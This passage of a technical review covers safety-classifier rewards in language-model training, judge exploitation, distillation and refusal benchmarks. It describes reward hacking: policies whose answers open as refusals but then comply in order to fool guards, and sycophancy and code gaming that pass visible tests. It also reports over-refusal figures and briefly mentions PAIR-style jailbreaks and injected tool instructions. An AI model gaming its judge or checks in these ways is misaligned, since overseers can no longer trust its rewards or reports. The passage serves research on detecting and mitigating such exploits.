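Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step. Of the 12,000 prompts in the pool, 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were general instructions. Most reward designs had two runs with different random seeds. The table shows the amount of passed harm for Llama, early and late in training:

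| Reward | Seed | Amount, by Qwen3Guard | Amount, by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1 | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Jev's probability | 2 | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev's probability and a helpfulness term | 1 | 1.25% → 0.47% | 0.45% → 0.41% |
| Jev's probability and a helpfulness term | 2 | 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.84% → 0.45% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 1 | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
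| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 2 | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard's probability | 1 | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard's probability | 2 | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

Across the two models, 11 runs used Jev's probability, including those with a helpfulness term. The amount fell in all 11 by Qwen3Guard's verdicts, and in 7 of them the fall was large enough to pass the test. It fell in 10 by gpt-oss-120b's verdicts.

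The yes-or-no reward used the same judge and failed, with the amount of passed harm rising by 1.5 and 1.7 points in the two runs. In the second run, passed harm nearly doubled while the total rate of harmful answers fell from 19.5% to 12.4%, so the total alone would have been misleading too. Attack success on HarmBench also fell, from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have accepted the policy.

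One likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward gives a slightly suspicious answer the same score as a clearly safe one, so GRPO can't push the policy away from the suspicious answer. As described earlier, the yes-or-no reward also left more groups without a learning signal.

The amount grew most on medical and mental-health prompts, by 5.2 and 6.7 points. It grew by 1.1 and 1.2 points on the other prompts, which could be chance, but those prompts made up about 90% of the harmful ones and so contributed most of the overall rise. The evidence that the reward does more damage on health prompts is weak, because the team split the prompts by subject after seeing the results and gpt-oss-120b's verdicts showed no significant change on the health prompts. Health advice is still worth checking separately.

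### The disagreement about WildGuard

With WildGuard as the reward, the verdicts of one reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, suggested exploitation. By those verdicts, the amount rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, which was statistically significant, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, which could be chance. By the verdicts of the other judge, Qwen3Guard, the amount barely changed in either run.

Most of the answers behind the significant rise began as refusals and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 such late answers "unsafe". This fits the earlier finding that guards can learn from their training labels to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. If both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard have that weakness, Qwen3Guard is a poor check on WildGuard, and the rise that gpt-oss-120b detected is probably real. The StrongREJECT scores also got worse in both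 runs, which suggests the same conclusion.

Training with WildGuard still removed a lot of harm. The shares and amounts imply that gpt-oss-120b judged about 10% of answers to harmful prompts to be harmful early in the first run and about 3% late in it. But WildGuard confidently passed about 10% of those harmful answers at the start and 66% at the end, so more training against it would have little effect on most of the remaining harm.

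These figures don't show that WildGuard is a worse judge than Jev, because WildGuard had a stricter threshold for a confident verdict and its runs covered only one policy with two seeds. No human checked the answers, so the rise depends on gpt-oss-120b's judgement.

### Auditing by hand

In the last stage, people label a sample of answers. Two annotators read 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability with a stronger KL penalty. Lee and colleagues deliberately oversampled the cases where the judges were uncertain or disagreed:

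| Kind of answer | Number | Harmful, by the final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both passed it | 98 | 0.1%, after adjusting for the sampling |
| Jev confidently passed it, Qwen3Guard flagged it | 60 | 13.3% |
| Jev was uncertain | 40 | 22.5% |
| Jev confidently flagged it | 2 | Not reported |

Most of the apparent confident misses were therefore false alarms by Qwen3Guard, which overstated the number of confident misses seven- to ninefold. "Flagged" includes Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, but counting only "unsafe" answers gave a similar 11.1%. The absolute amounts in the training table are probably too high for the same reason. The trends could still be right if the reference judge's false alarms stayed about as common throughout training, but the audit didn't test this because it covered only the end of training.

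The annotators also disagreed a lot, with a kappa of 0.21. In the second row, at least one annotator called 33.3% of the answers harmful, but they never both called the same confident miss harmful. Many of these answers may be borderline rather than clear failures. A developer who copies the audit should first write more detailed labeling rules and have the annotators discuss a few dozen examples. Otherwise, the result will depend heavily on which annotator's labels the developer uses.

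The whole sample contained 10 confident misses, according to the final labels. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge in some of the runs, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and no others. Tang and Zheng's review also found that a fallback judge may repeat the cheaper judge's confident errors. Ten answers are too few to estimate how much a frontier model would miss, but enough to show that it can't replace the human audit.

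GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge, was more useful where Jev was uncertain. It caught 7 of the 9 harmful answers there, but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. When the team included GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in Llama's reward, refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts rose from 28.7% to 49.7% with one seed and 39.3% with the other. It wasn't clear whether this made Llama safer than using Jev's probability alone. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8% of the harmless answers and might have done better, but the team didn't train with it.

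### Safety, refusals and helpfulness

The team also ran the usual benchmarks. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are below, with the two seeds separated by a slash:

| Reward | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | AlpacaEval wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | |
| Jev's probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 16.3% / 16.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 27.5% / 33.9% |
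| Jev's probability and a helpfulness term | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0% / 6.3% | 59.1% / 19.6% | 40.3% / 45.2% |

Jev's probability with a helpfulness term has the best results on HarmBench and AlpacaEval, and it also reduced passed harm in both runs. No reward is clearly best on refusals. WildGuard's two runs ended 39.5 points apart, which is more than the difference between most of the rewards.

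For Qwen2.5-7B the helpfulness term worked less well. Attack success fell from 24.0% to 2.7% with one seed and 11.7% with the other, but refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 17.9% to 70.2% and 26.6%. On XSTest's harmless prompts, refusals rose from 8.4% to 24.4% and 10.4%. A reward can therefore pass the test for exploitation and still produce a policy that refuses far too much.

Attack success also varied widely within a single run. With WildGuard's probability and the first seed, it was 38.3% at step 100, worse than before training, but fell to 4.0% by step 300. With Jev's probability and the second seed, it rose from 1.3% at step 200 to 15.3% at step 300. This is another reason to save several versions of the policy and test each one.

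The study used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained only small adapters added to their weights. Larger models might find more errors in the judge, or need fewer errors to earn a high reward. The procedure costs little to repeat on another model. A 300-step run took about six hours on one GPU, and Jev's verdicts cost about $2.

### If the policy exploits the judge

When more harmful responses pass the classifier, the quickest fix is to return to a policy checkpoint from before the rise. If training used the classifier's yes-or-no verdict, an easy next step is to use its probability instead. A developer can also limit how far the policy moves during training, add more classifiers, or improve the existing one.

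A stronger KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* it did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model. Stopping training earlier would presumably have had much the same effect. Lee and colleagues did two runs with ten times the KL penalty and half the learning rate, and both ended with about as much passed harm as the less successful of their two main runs.

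Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several remedies. They first train one model, the hacker, to earn high rewards by exploiting a fixed reward model. At the same time, they train a small classifier, the auditor, to recognise those exploits from the reward model's internal activations. Then they train the real policy with the reward

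$$r = R(x,y) \cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where A is the auditor's probability that the answer is genuinely good, and γ sets how strongly suspicion reduces the reward. An answer with a reward of 0.9 and an A of 0.1 earns only 0.09 when γ is 1.

They tested this on problems other than harm. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing the visible tests without solving the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B:

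| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| PPO with the average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| PPO with a reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

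The KL penalty reduced both exploits but also removed much of the gain in helpfulness. Averaging several reward models worked only slightly better, probably because models trained on similar data share many errors, as Jev and the open guards do. The auditor worked much better than either and preserved almost all of the helpfulness.

The auditor might also work with a safety classifier, although Beigi and colleagues didn't test one. The auditor needs the judge's internal activations, so it could work with WildGuard or Qwen3Guard but not with a hosted judge like Jev. The developer would also need reliable examples of genuinely safe answers and of exploits, and these examples are harder to check for harm than for code.

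A simpler remedy is to retrain the guard on the confident misses that the human audit finds, together with similar answers that are safe. Without the safe answers, the guard may learn to flag anything on the same subject. Safe RLHF similarly uses repeated rounds of labelling and training. The gains shrink with each round, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A retrained guard also counts as a new judge, so the developer has to set a new threshold and repeat the tests before using it as a reward.

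## Fitting the safety term into a full training run

Most of the experiments so far trained a policy for safety alone, or for safety and helpfulness. A developer building a complete assistant also has to train it for coding, mathematics, tool use and much else. The safety term then gets a small share of the run, and the rest of the training can weaken its effect.

### All tasks at once, or one after another

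NVIDIA trains its Nemotron 3 models on many environments, each a set of prompts with a rule or a judge that scores the answers. Its earlier models had separate reinforcement learning stages for different tasks. The white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all environments together is more stable and less prone to reward hacking, and that separate stages often made some abilities worse. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on a single environment caused severe losses on other benchmarks. Neither paper gives figures for safety, but their findings are a good reason not to give safety its own stage.

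Super's main stage has 21 environments, two of them for safety. One discourages needless refusals and the other trains resistance to jailbreaks. To find difficult jailbreaks, NVIDIA ran PAIR-style attacks on an early, fine-tuned version of Super and kept the rewordings that often worked. The next stage leaves out safety and covers only software engineering, which is separate because its answers take much longer to generate. Safety returns in the last reinforcement learning stage, which uses a reward model that follows written principles, some of them about safety.

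*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a drawback of joint training. As the number of environments grows, each one supplies fewer prompts per batch and its signal gets weaker. Each of Super's steps uses 256 prompts, so a 5% share for safety would be about 13 prompts.

For Ultra, NVIDIA kept the joint stage, with safety in it, and then trained more than ten specialised models. It merged their skills through on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) writes an answer and a specialised model (the teacher) computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of token y is

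$$A = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y)$$

If the student opens an answer with "Sorry" 60% of the time and the teacher would do so 30% of the time, the advantage is log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69, and training makes that opening less likely. Because this training uses no safety judge, the student can learn the teacher's over-refusal, and any harmful answers that the teacher's judge missed, along with its good behaviour.

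### Reflection's Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a safety term in a large run. Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, is the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. Reflection trained two teachers from the same checkpoint, one for coding, mathematics and tool use, and another, called the alignment teacher, for safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness. It then distilled both into a single student.

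Safety made up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's fine-tuning examples and had a fixed weight of 5% in its reinforcement learning. Most of the safety prompts were single requests, and the rest were longer conversations, jailbreaks and agent tasks. Reflection dropped the tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably, and used one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones.

The judge gets different information for each kind of task:

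| Task | What the judge sees besides the answer |
|---|---|
| Single request | The request |
| Conversation | The earlier turns as well |
| Jailbreak | The original request behind the disguise |
| Agent task | The earlier turns and the unsafe action |

Showing the judge the original request made it more accurate on jailbreaks that encode the request or hide it among harmless questions. Other developers could easily copy this, since anyone who generates jailbreaks from plain requests already has the originals.

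The judge then decides whether the policy answered, refused or "pivoted" (helped with something else, such as finding a helpline). To pass, a response must attempt a harmless request and refuse or pivot on a harmful one. A curt refusal of a harmful request therefore gets the same reward as a useful alternative, as in the toy example at the start. In Reflection's safety tests, which use a similar rule, a reply that addresses a harmful request only in general terms counts as answered and fails. Such a reply would often score well under OpenAI's safe-completion reward.

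This judge doesn't appear to be an open safety classifier. Reflection calls the judge its own and doesn't name the underlying model. The judge labels how the policy responded, not whether the text is harmful.

The 1:5 mixture strongly favours refusal, since a policy that refused everything would pass five sixths of the safety tasks, compared with half in an even mixture. In TARS, compliance with harmless prompts fell as the share of harmful prompts rose, and something similar seems to have happened here. On Reflection's own conversational test, reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests (including pivots) by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%.

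These are relative changes. The released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. If each change is relative to the stage before, the earlier figures were roughly as follows:

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teacher after fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| Alignment teacher after reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
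| Released model after distillation | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Distillation appears to have undone much of the safety training, but the student may instead have started with little of it. Reflection made the student by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original checkpoint, rather than the alignment teacher, on both teachers' fine-tuning data and some of their answers. The alignment teacher then supervised every safety prompt. If the student's scores started near those in the first row, distillation moved them only part of the way towards those in the second. The student would then have picked up about 40% of the teacher's safety gain and about 15% of its increase in over-refusal, which is a good trade. Reflection doesn't offer this explanation, and confirming it would require the student's score before distillation.

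A developer that distils should choose its safety teacher by testing the student, because a teacher that looks too cautious may produce a student that is not overly cautious. Compressing the finished model's weights mattered much less. The 4-bit version refused or redirected 88.5% of harmful requests, compared with 89.7% for the 8-bit version.

The released Beam still refuses some harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In the test, it complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests and 70.8% of harmless requests in a grey area. It refused only 2.3% of 100,000 real user prompts, about the same as other open models, so the over-refusal seems concentrated on subjects close to the harm categories. The conversational test grades answers much as the training judge does, which probably makes the refusal figures look better than they should.

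### Side effects between tasks

Even a small environment can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Reflection trained the alignment teacher on tasks where it had to ask a simulated user for missing details, and the model began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. So Reflection added two graders to the helpfulness reward, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content, which includes unwarranted refusals. Each grader lowers the reward by a factor that depends on how often its flags match human labels. The withheld-content grader also discourages over-refusal outside the safety environment, and may control it better than adding more harmless safety prompts would.

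Reflection also found a way to forecast which behaviours training will amplify. Let q be the share of answers that show some behaviour, and g the number of standard deviations by which their rewards exceed those of the other answers to the same prompt. Advantages average zero within a group, so answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of g(1 − q) and the others −gq. Weighting each by how often it occurs and taking the difference gives the rate at which the behaviour's log-odds L change:

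$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,q(1-q)$$

The constant k depends on the training recipe, and Reflection fitted it on one completed run. A few dozen scored groups are enough to measure q and g before training starts. Across 318 runs, a related formula for the reward itself predicted the actual gains with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best of several answers.

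Reflection used the forecasts on habits such as excessive formatting, but they should work for refusals too. A developer could measure how often the fine-tuned model refuses harmless lookalikes and whether those refusals receive above-average reward. If they do, g is positive and over-refusal will grow. Fine-tuning has to come first because, under the formula, the share of safe, useful replies grows about 13 times more slowly when they make up 2% of answers than when they make up half.

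### How large the teacher and the judge should be

In an early experiment, Reflection trained alignment teachers with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters on the same data and recipe. The larger one's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower in relative terms, and its pass rate on harmful requests was 3.1% lower. A larger model can probably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them more reliably. But this is one comparison on a preliminary version of the test, and part of the gain may come from the larger model answering more requests of every kind.

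That experiment varied policy size but kept the same judge. The evidence on judge size comes from helpfulness rewards. NVIDIA found that larger policies increasingly exploit flaws in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable, so it built a new reward model from Ultra. Even reward models that reason before scoring had left substantial failures. Reflection's first helpfulness recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its judge. The recipe improved after Reflection switched to stronger judges and harder comparison answers, and again after it fixed specific exploits.

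Safety judges may need less capacity than models that rank good answers, because recognising a harmful answer is often easier than choosing the better of two good ones. But a small guard that works well with a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters needs retesting before it judges one with hundreds of billions.

### Released classifiers and in-house judges

Super is the clearest example of a large general-purpose model trained with a released classifier in its reward. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, a guide to Super's main training stage, lists Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B as the safety judge. According to NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* page, the classifier labels whether the request is harmful and whether the answer is harmful or a refusal, and it can generate reasoning before its labels.

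Like the guard that screened Nemotron 3 Nano's data, this judge had probably already been trained on some of the prompts. NVIDIA's *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b* model card lists Nemotron Content Safety v2 among the model's training data, and NVIDIA built Super's jailbreaks from a set of fine-tuning prompts that includes the same dataset.

The over-refusal environment uses a general language model with written instructions. In NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge* tutorial, an answer that complies earns 1, a refusal or an empty answer earns 0, and an unclear verdict earns 0.5.

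For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA also used a safety classifier one step earlier, to build comparisons for training the reward model. On harmless prompts, the better answer was one that the classifier passed, and the worse one was a refusal produced on purpose. On harmful prompts, the worse answer was unsafe, and NVIDIA either produced it with jailbreak templates or found it with the classifier. A reward model trained this way learns to penalise both needless refusals and unsafe answers, but it can also learn the classifier's mistakes.

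| Model | Safety judge in reinforcement learning | Kind of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Qwen3Guard-4B | Released classifier |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, plus an instructed judge for over-refusal | Released classifier and general model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (injected instructions) | A check of the agent's tool calls | Fixed rule |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A safety reward model | In-house |
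| Beam | A context-aware judge | In-house |

Both released classifiers in the table come from the company that trained the policy, so the table is weak evidence that another company's guard would work in a large run, although the smaller experiments with WildGuard show that one can work. DeepSeek's reward model gives a score, while Beam's judge only passes or fails an answer.

Ultra's fixed rule is used to train a specialised teacher to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents and tool results. The agent passes if it doesn't call the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen inputs. This avoids a classifier's errors, but an agent that does nothing also passes. When Reflection tested Ultra using Reflection's agent software, one kind of attack succeeded 1.2% of the time, but even with no attack, Ultra completed only 60.8% of the same test's tasks. Reflection notes that the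 attack success rate was low partly because Ultra sometimes took no action. The software was built for a competitor's model, which may also have put Ultra at a disadvantage.

It's still unclear from NVIDIA's newest models how best to protect safety during distillation. In the first distillation stage for the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), an alignment teacher supervises 30% of the training, though "alignment" may not include harmful requests. Another 10% goes to a "self-anchor", which presumably keeps the student close to its earlier behaviour. Ultra's student likewise serves as its own teacher in areas without a specialist. Using the student as its own teacher seems a sensible way to preserve the effects of a safety stage that already works.

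### Effects on mathematics, code and reasoning

The best available check is to compare Beam with the teacher that specialised in coding and mathematics:

| Benchmark | Specialised teacher | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.2 | 90.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 47.2 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 80.6 | 81.1 |
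| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 43.4 | 40.2 |

Beam scored higher on six of the ten benchmarks in Reflection's comparison and lower on four. A model can evidently learn from a safety-trained teacher without a general loss of skill. But the comparison covers everything the alignment teacher taught, and Reflection doesn't report results for a version of Beam without safety training, so gains from other data could hide a small loss from safety training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, whose reinforcement learning was entirely about safety, lost 4.7 points on GPQA in thinking mode. This is consistent with the case for mixing safety with other tasks, but the two models differ in too many ways to prove that mixing prevents such losses.

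Merging can also leave a model with two sets of habits, each triggered by a different style of prompt. Reflection tested for this by putting hard reasoning problems into casual conversations, and reasoning held up. However, the models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a new output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher. The reverse test, which matters more for safety, is whether the model still refuses a harmful request in the middle of a coding task.

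### Running costs

The judge adds little computation. Super generates 4,096 answers per step, 16 for each of 256 prompts, and each answer can run to tens of thousands of tokens. If 5% of those answers were for safety prompts, the judge would give about 205 verdicts per step. NVIDIA lists a single L40S, a mid-range data-centre GPU, as the supported hardware for its 4B classifier, and the tutorial's over-refusal judge writes at most 1,024 tokens per verdict.

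The practical difficulty is keeping the judge available. In its *Nemotron 3 Super* training guide, NVIDIA tells developers to reserve extra machines for stages with GPU judges, and an overloaded judge can time out. In NVIDIA's over-refusal environment, an answer earns 0.5 if judging fails. If 15 of 16 answers earn 1 and the other earns 0.5 because of a timeout, standard GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about −3.9, the same as if it had earned 0. In some of its other training, Reflection counts an answer as failed if the judge still doesn't respond after several tries. This prevents unchecked answers from earning a reward, but it can also punish good ones. For a safety term, it is better to retry the judge and, if it still fails, leave the answer out of the group.

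## Measuring safety, refusal and helpfulness after training

To find out whether training has improved the model, the developer needs a test that is separate from the reward:

1. Collect harmful requests (including jailbreaks), harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary requests. None of them should have played a part in training.
2. Have the starting model and the trained policy answer all of them, with the same system prompt and sampling settings.
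3. Have a judge unrelated to the training judge label each answer to the harmful and harmful-looking requests as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer.
4. Have a judge compare the two models' answers to the ordinary requests.
5. Label a few hundred answers by hand, without looking at the judge's labels.
6. Report harmful answers, needless refusals and helpfulness together, for both models.

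The system prompt alone can change a model's measured refusal rate. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of harmless prompts with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without one.

For ordinary requests, the judge should get each pair of answers in both orders, because a judge with consistent verdicts can still be biased by position. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites a study of two commercially used judges that gave nearly the same verdicts when rerun but strongly favoured answers in a certain position.

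Studies disagree on how closely safety and over-refusal are linked. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too (rank correlation 0.89). *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. The studies covered different models and measured safety differently, with *OR-Bench* counting refusals of harmful prompts and *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* counting harmful answers.

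Averages can also hide problems with particular subjects. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people.

### Why the training judge can't give the grade

Training changes the share of harmful answers that a judge misses, so the judge can misstate how much a model has improved. It would measure the relative improvement correctly only if that share stayed the same. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers are harmful and the judge misses a quarter of them, so it reports 15%. After training, 8% are harmful, but most of those are of a kind the judge misses, so it catches only a quarter of them and reports 2%. The reported rate of harmful answers falls by 87%, while the true rate falls by 60%.

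For this reason, the Qwen team did not use its guard model for grading, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains. The two judges it used instead gave the hybrid policy different safety ratings.

A judge that shares a base model, training data or labels with the training judge may miss the same harmful answers. It may also be lenient towards models from its own family. Al Hasan and Biswas used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B as judges. On ToxiGen, the Llama judge rated 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers harmful, and the Qwen judge rated 1.12% harmful. The Llama judge may be too lenient, or the Qwen judge too strict. One author checked 50 cases where the judges were said to disagree, and reports agreeing with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges disagreed on all 50, those counts could add up to at most 50, so they can't both be right and the check doesn't settle which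 explanation is correct.

### How far judges agree

Judges agree much more about refusals than about harm. Across Al Hasan and Biswas's models, the refusal rates measured by the two judges had a correlation of 0.99, while the rates of harmful answers they measured had a correlation of only 0.36. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help, which are common after safety training.

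In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language models and three people rated 80 samples of reasoning and final answers. On final answers, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.82, slightly above the 0.78 between people. Models' agreement with people varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognised violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

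The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. If 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, an answer counted as harmful only if two experts both called it harmful, and the judge agreed with the resulting labels 77.9% of the time. But the judge and the experts called most of the answers harmful, so chance alone would produce about 66% agreement, and kappa is only 0.34.

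A judge that agrees well with human labels in a published study may not do so on a newly trained policy's answers. Lyu and Rahmani cite work by Schwinn and colleagues in which judges of harm performed close to chance on some answers to adversarial attacks. The developer therefore needs human labels for its own policy's answers. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) is a good example to follow. Its main judge came from a company whose models weren't in the test, and a judge from another company rescored 250 answers. A person then labelled 185 answers, including additional harmful ones, without seeing the judge's labels. Kappa between the person and the main judge was 0.86 for harmful answers and 0.91 for refusals.

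### What is in XSTest and OR-Bench

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 harmless prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, violence in video games, historical events and private details of fictional characters. They also made 200 harmful prompts by slightly editing the harmless prompts, for example by changing the thing to kill from a Python process to a person.

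With only 250 prompts, one type can dominate the result. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of them, and 13 of those were about fictional characters. The prompts are short English questions, and many newer models answer nearly all of them. Röttger and colleagues point out that XSTest can reveal weaknesses, but passing it doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated in general.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Human readers judged that Llama 2 fully or partly refused 59.6% of the harmless prompts. Searching the same answers for phrases such as "I cannot" gave 48.4%, and using GPT-4 as the judge gave 36.0%. Rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both graded answers in the same way.

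OR-Bench is much larger, at about 80,000 prompts, because language models wrote it. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each one into five that should be harmless. In one example, a question about breaking into a house becomes a question from someone who has lost their keys. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. A rewrite they flagged as unsafe still went into the benchmark if Mistral 7B gave a safe answer to it.

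Most studies use OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a harder subset of 1,319 prompts that were each refused by at least three large models. This selection inflates refusal rates. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models used to select the prompts, refused 9% of the full set and 91% of the hard one. Refusal rates on the hard set are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet a refusal.

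Some of the "harmless" labels are also disputable. Two experts who reviewed the 1,319 hard prompts for Cui and colleagues flagged only 38. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed a tenth of the set to 20 volunteers for *ORFuzz*, a majority considered about half of the prompts toxic. Nearly all of them objected to a question about expressing controversial opinions online without detection. The two groups applied different standards. OR-Bench counts a prompt as harmless if a safe and helpful answer exists, while the volunteers judged the request itself.

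The results depend heavily on which prompts count as harmless. On average, the volunteers thought Llama 3.1 8B had refused about 58% of the time, but only 13% of the prompts were both refused and harmless in the majority's view. A developer should label the test prompts under its own rules and report the refusal rate with and without the disputed ones.

An experiment can also use OR-Bench for both training and testing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, used 1,000 prompts from the full set to weight their training examples and tested on the hard subset. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 16 test prompts, plus some other rewrites of the requests behind the test prompts. Even without exact duplicates, the policy could learn Mixtral's style of writing harmless requests. Their method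 cut Llama 3 8B's refusals from 65% to 39% on OR-Bench. It also cut them from 44% to 25% on FalseReject, a separate test, so overlap probably doesn't explain most of the gain on OR-Bench.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the prompts that users might send. If a model refuses a share p of n prompts, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model refuses 20 of 250 prompts, its refusal rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 percentage points either way, or 4.6% to 11.4%. At the same refusal rate, 1,319 prompts would narrow the interval to 1.5 points either way, and about 2,800 would narrow it to one point.

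The formula fails when the count is zero, because it gives an interval of zero width. A model that refuses none of 250 prompts could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 1.2%. The interval also does not account for the judge's mistakes or any difference between the test prompts and what real users ask.

A reported refusal rate may use the wrong denominator. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Falcon3-7B refused 8.89% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but no whole number of refusals out of the 250 harmless prompts gives that rate. The figure matches 40 refusals out of all 450 prompts, harmless and harmful, and their other XSTest rates fit the same pattern. If all 40 refusals were of harmless prompts, the real rate is 16%.

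### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose the starting model refuses 20 of 250 harmless prompts and the trained policy refuses 30. If each model had answered a different set of prompts, the increase would be 4 points with an interval of 5.2 points either way, so it could easily be chance. When both answer the same prompts, the developer can see where they differ:

| | Policy refuses | Policy answers |
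|---|---|---|
| Starting model refuses | 17 | 3 |
| Starting model answers | 13 | 217 |

The 234 prompts on which the models behave alike give no information about which one refuses more. Of the other 16, the policy alone refuses 13. McNemar's test shows that a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time if both models were equally likely to be the one refusing. The interval for the increase shrinks to about 3.1 points either way, so over-refusal probably rose.

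The same method works for harmful answers. Reading the prompts on which the models differ also helps, since 13 new refusals about medication need a different remedy from 13 about video games.

### Seeds and checkpoints

Testing on more prompts measures one trained model more precisely, but another run of the same recipe may produce a very different model. The Jev study's two WildGuard runs differed by 39.5 points, far more than the sampling error on OR-Bench's 1,319 hard prompts, which is at most 2.7 points either way.

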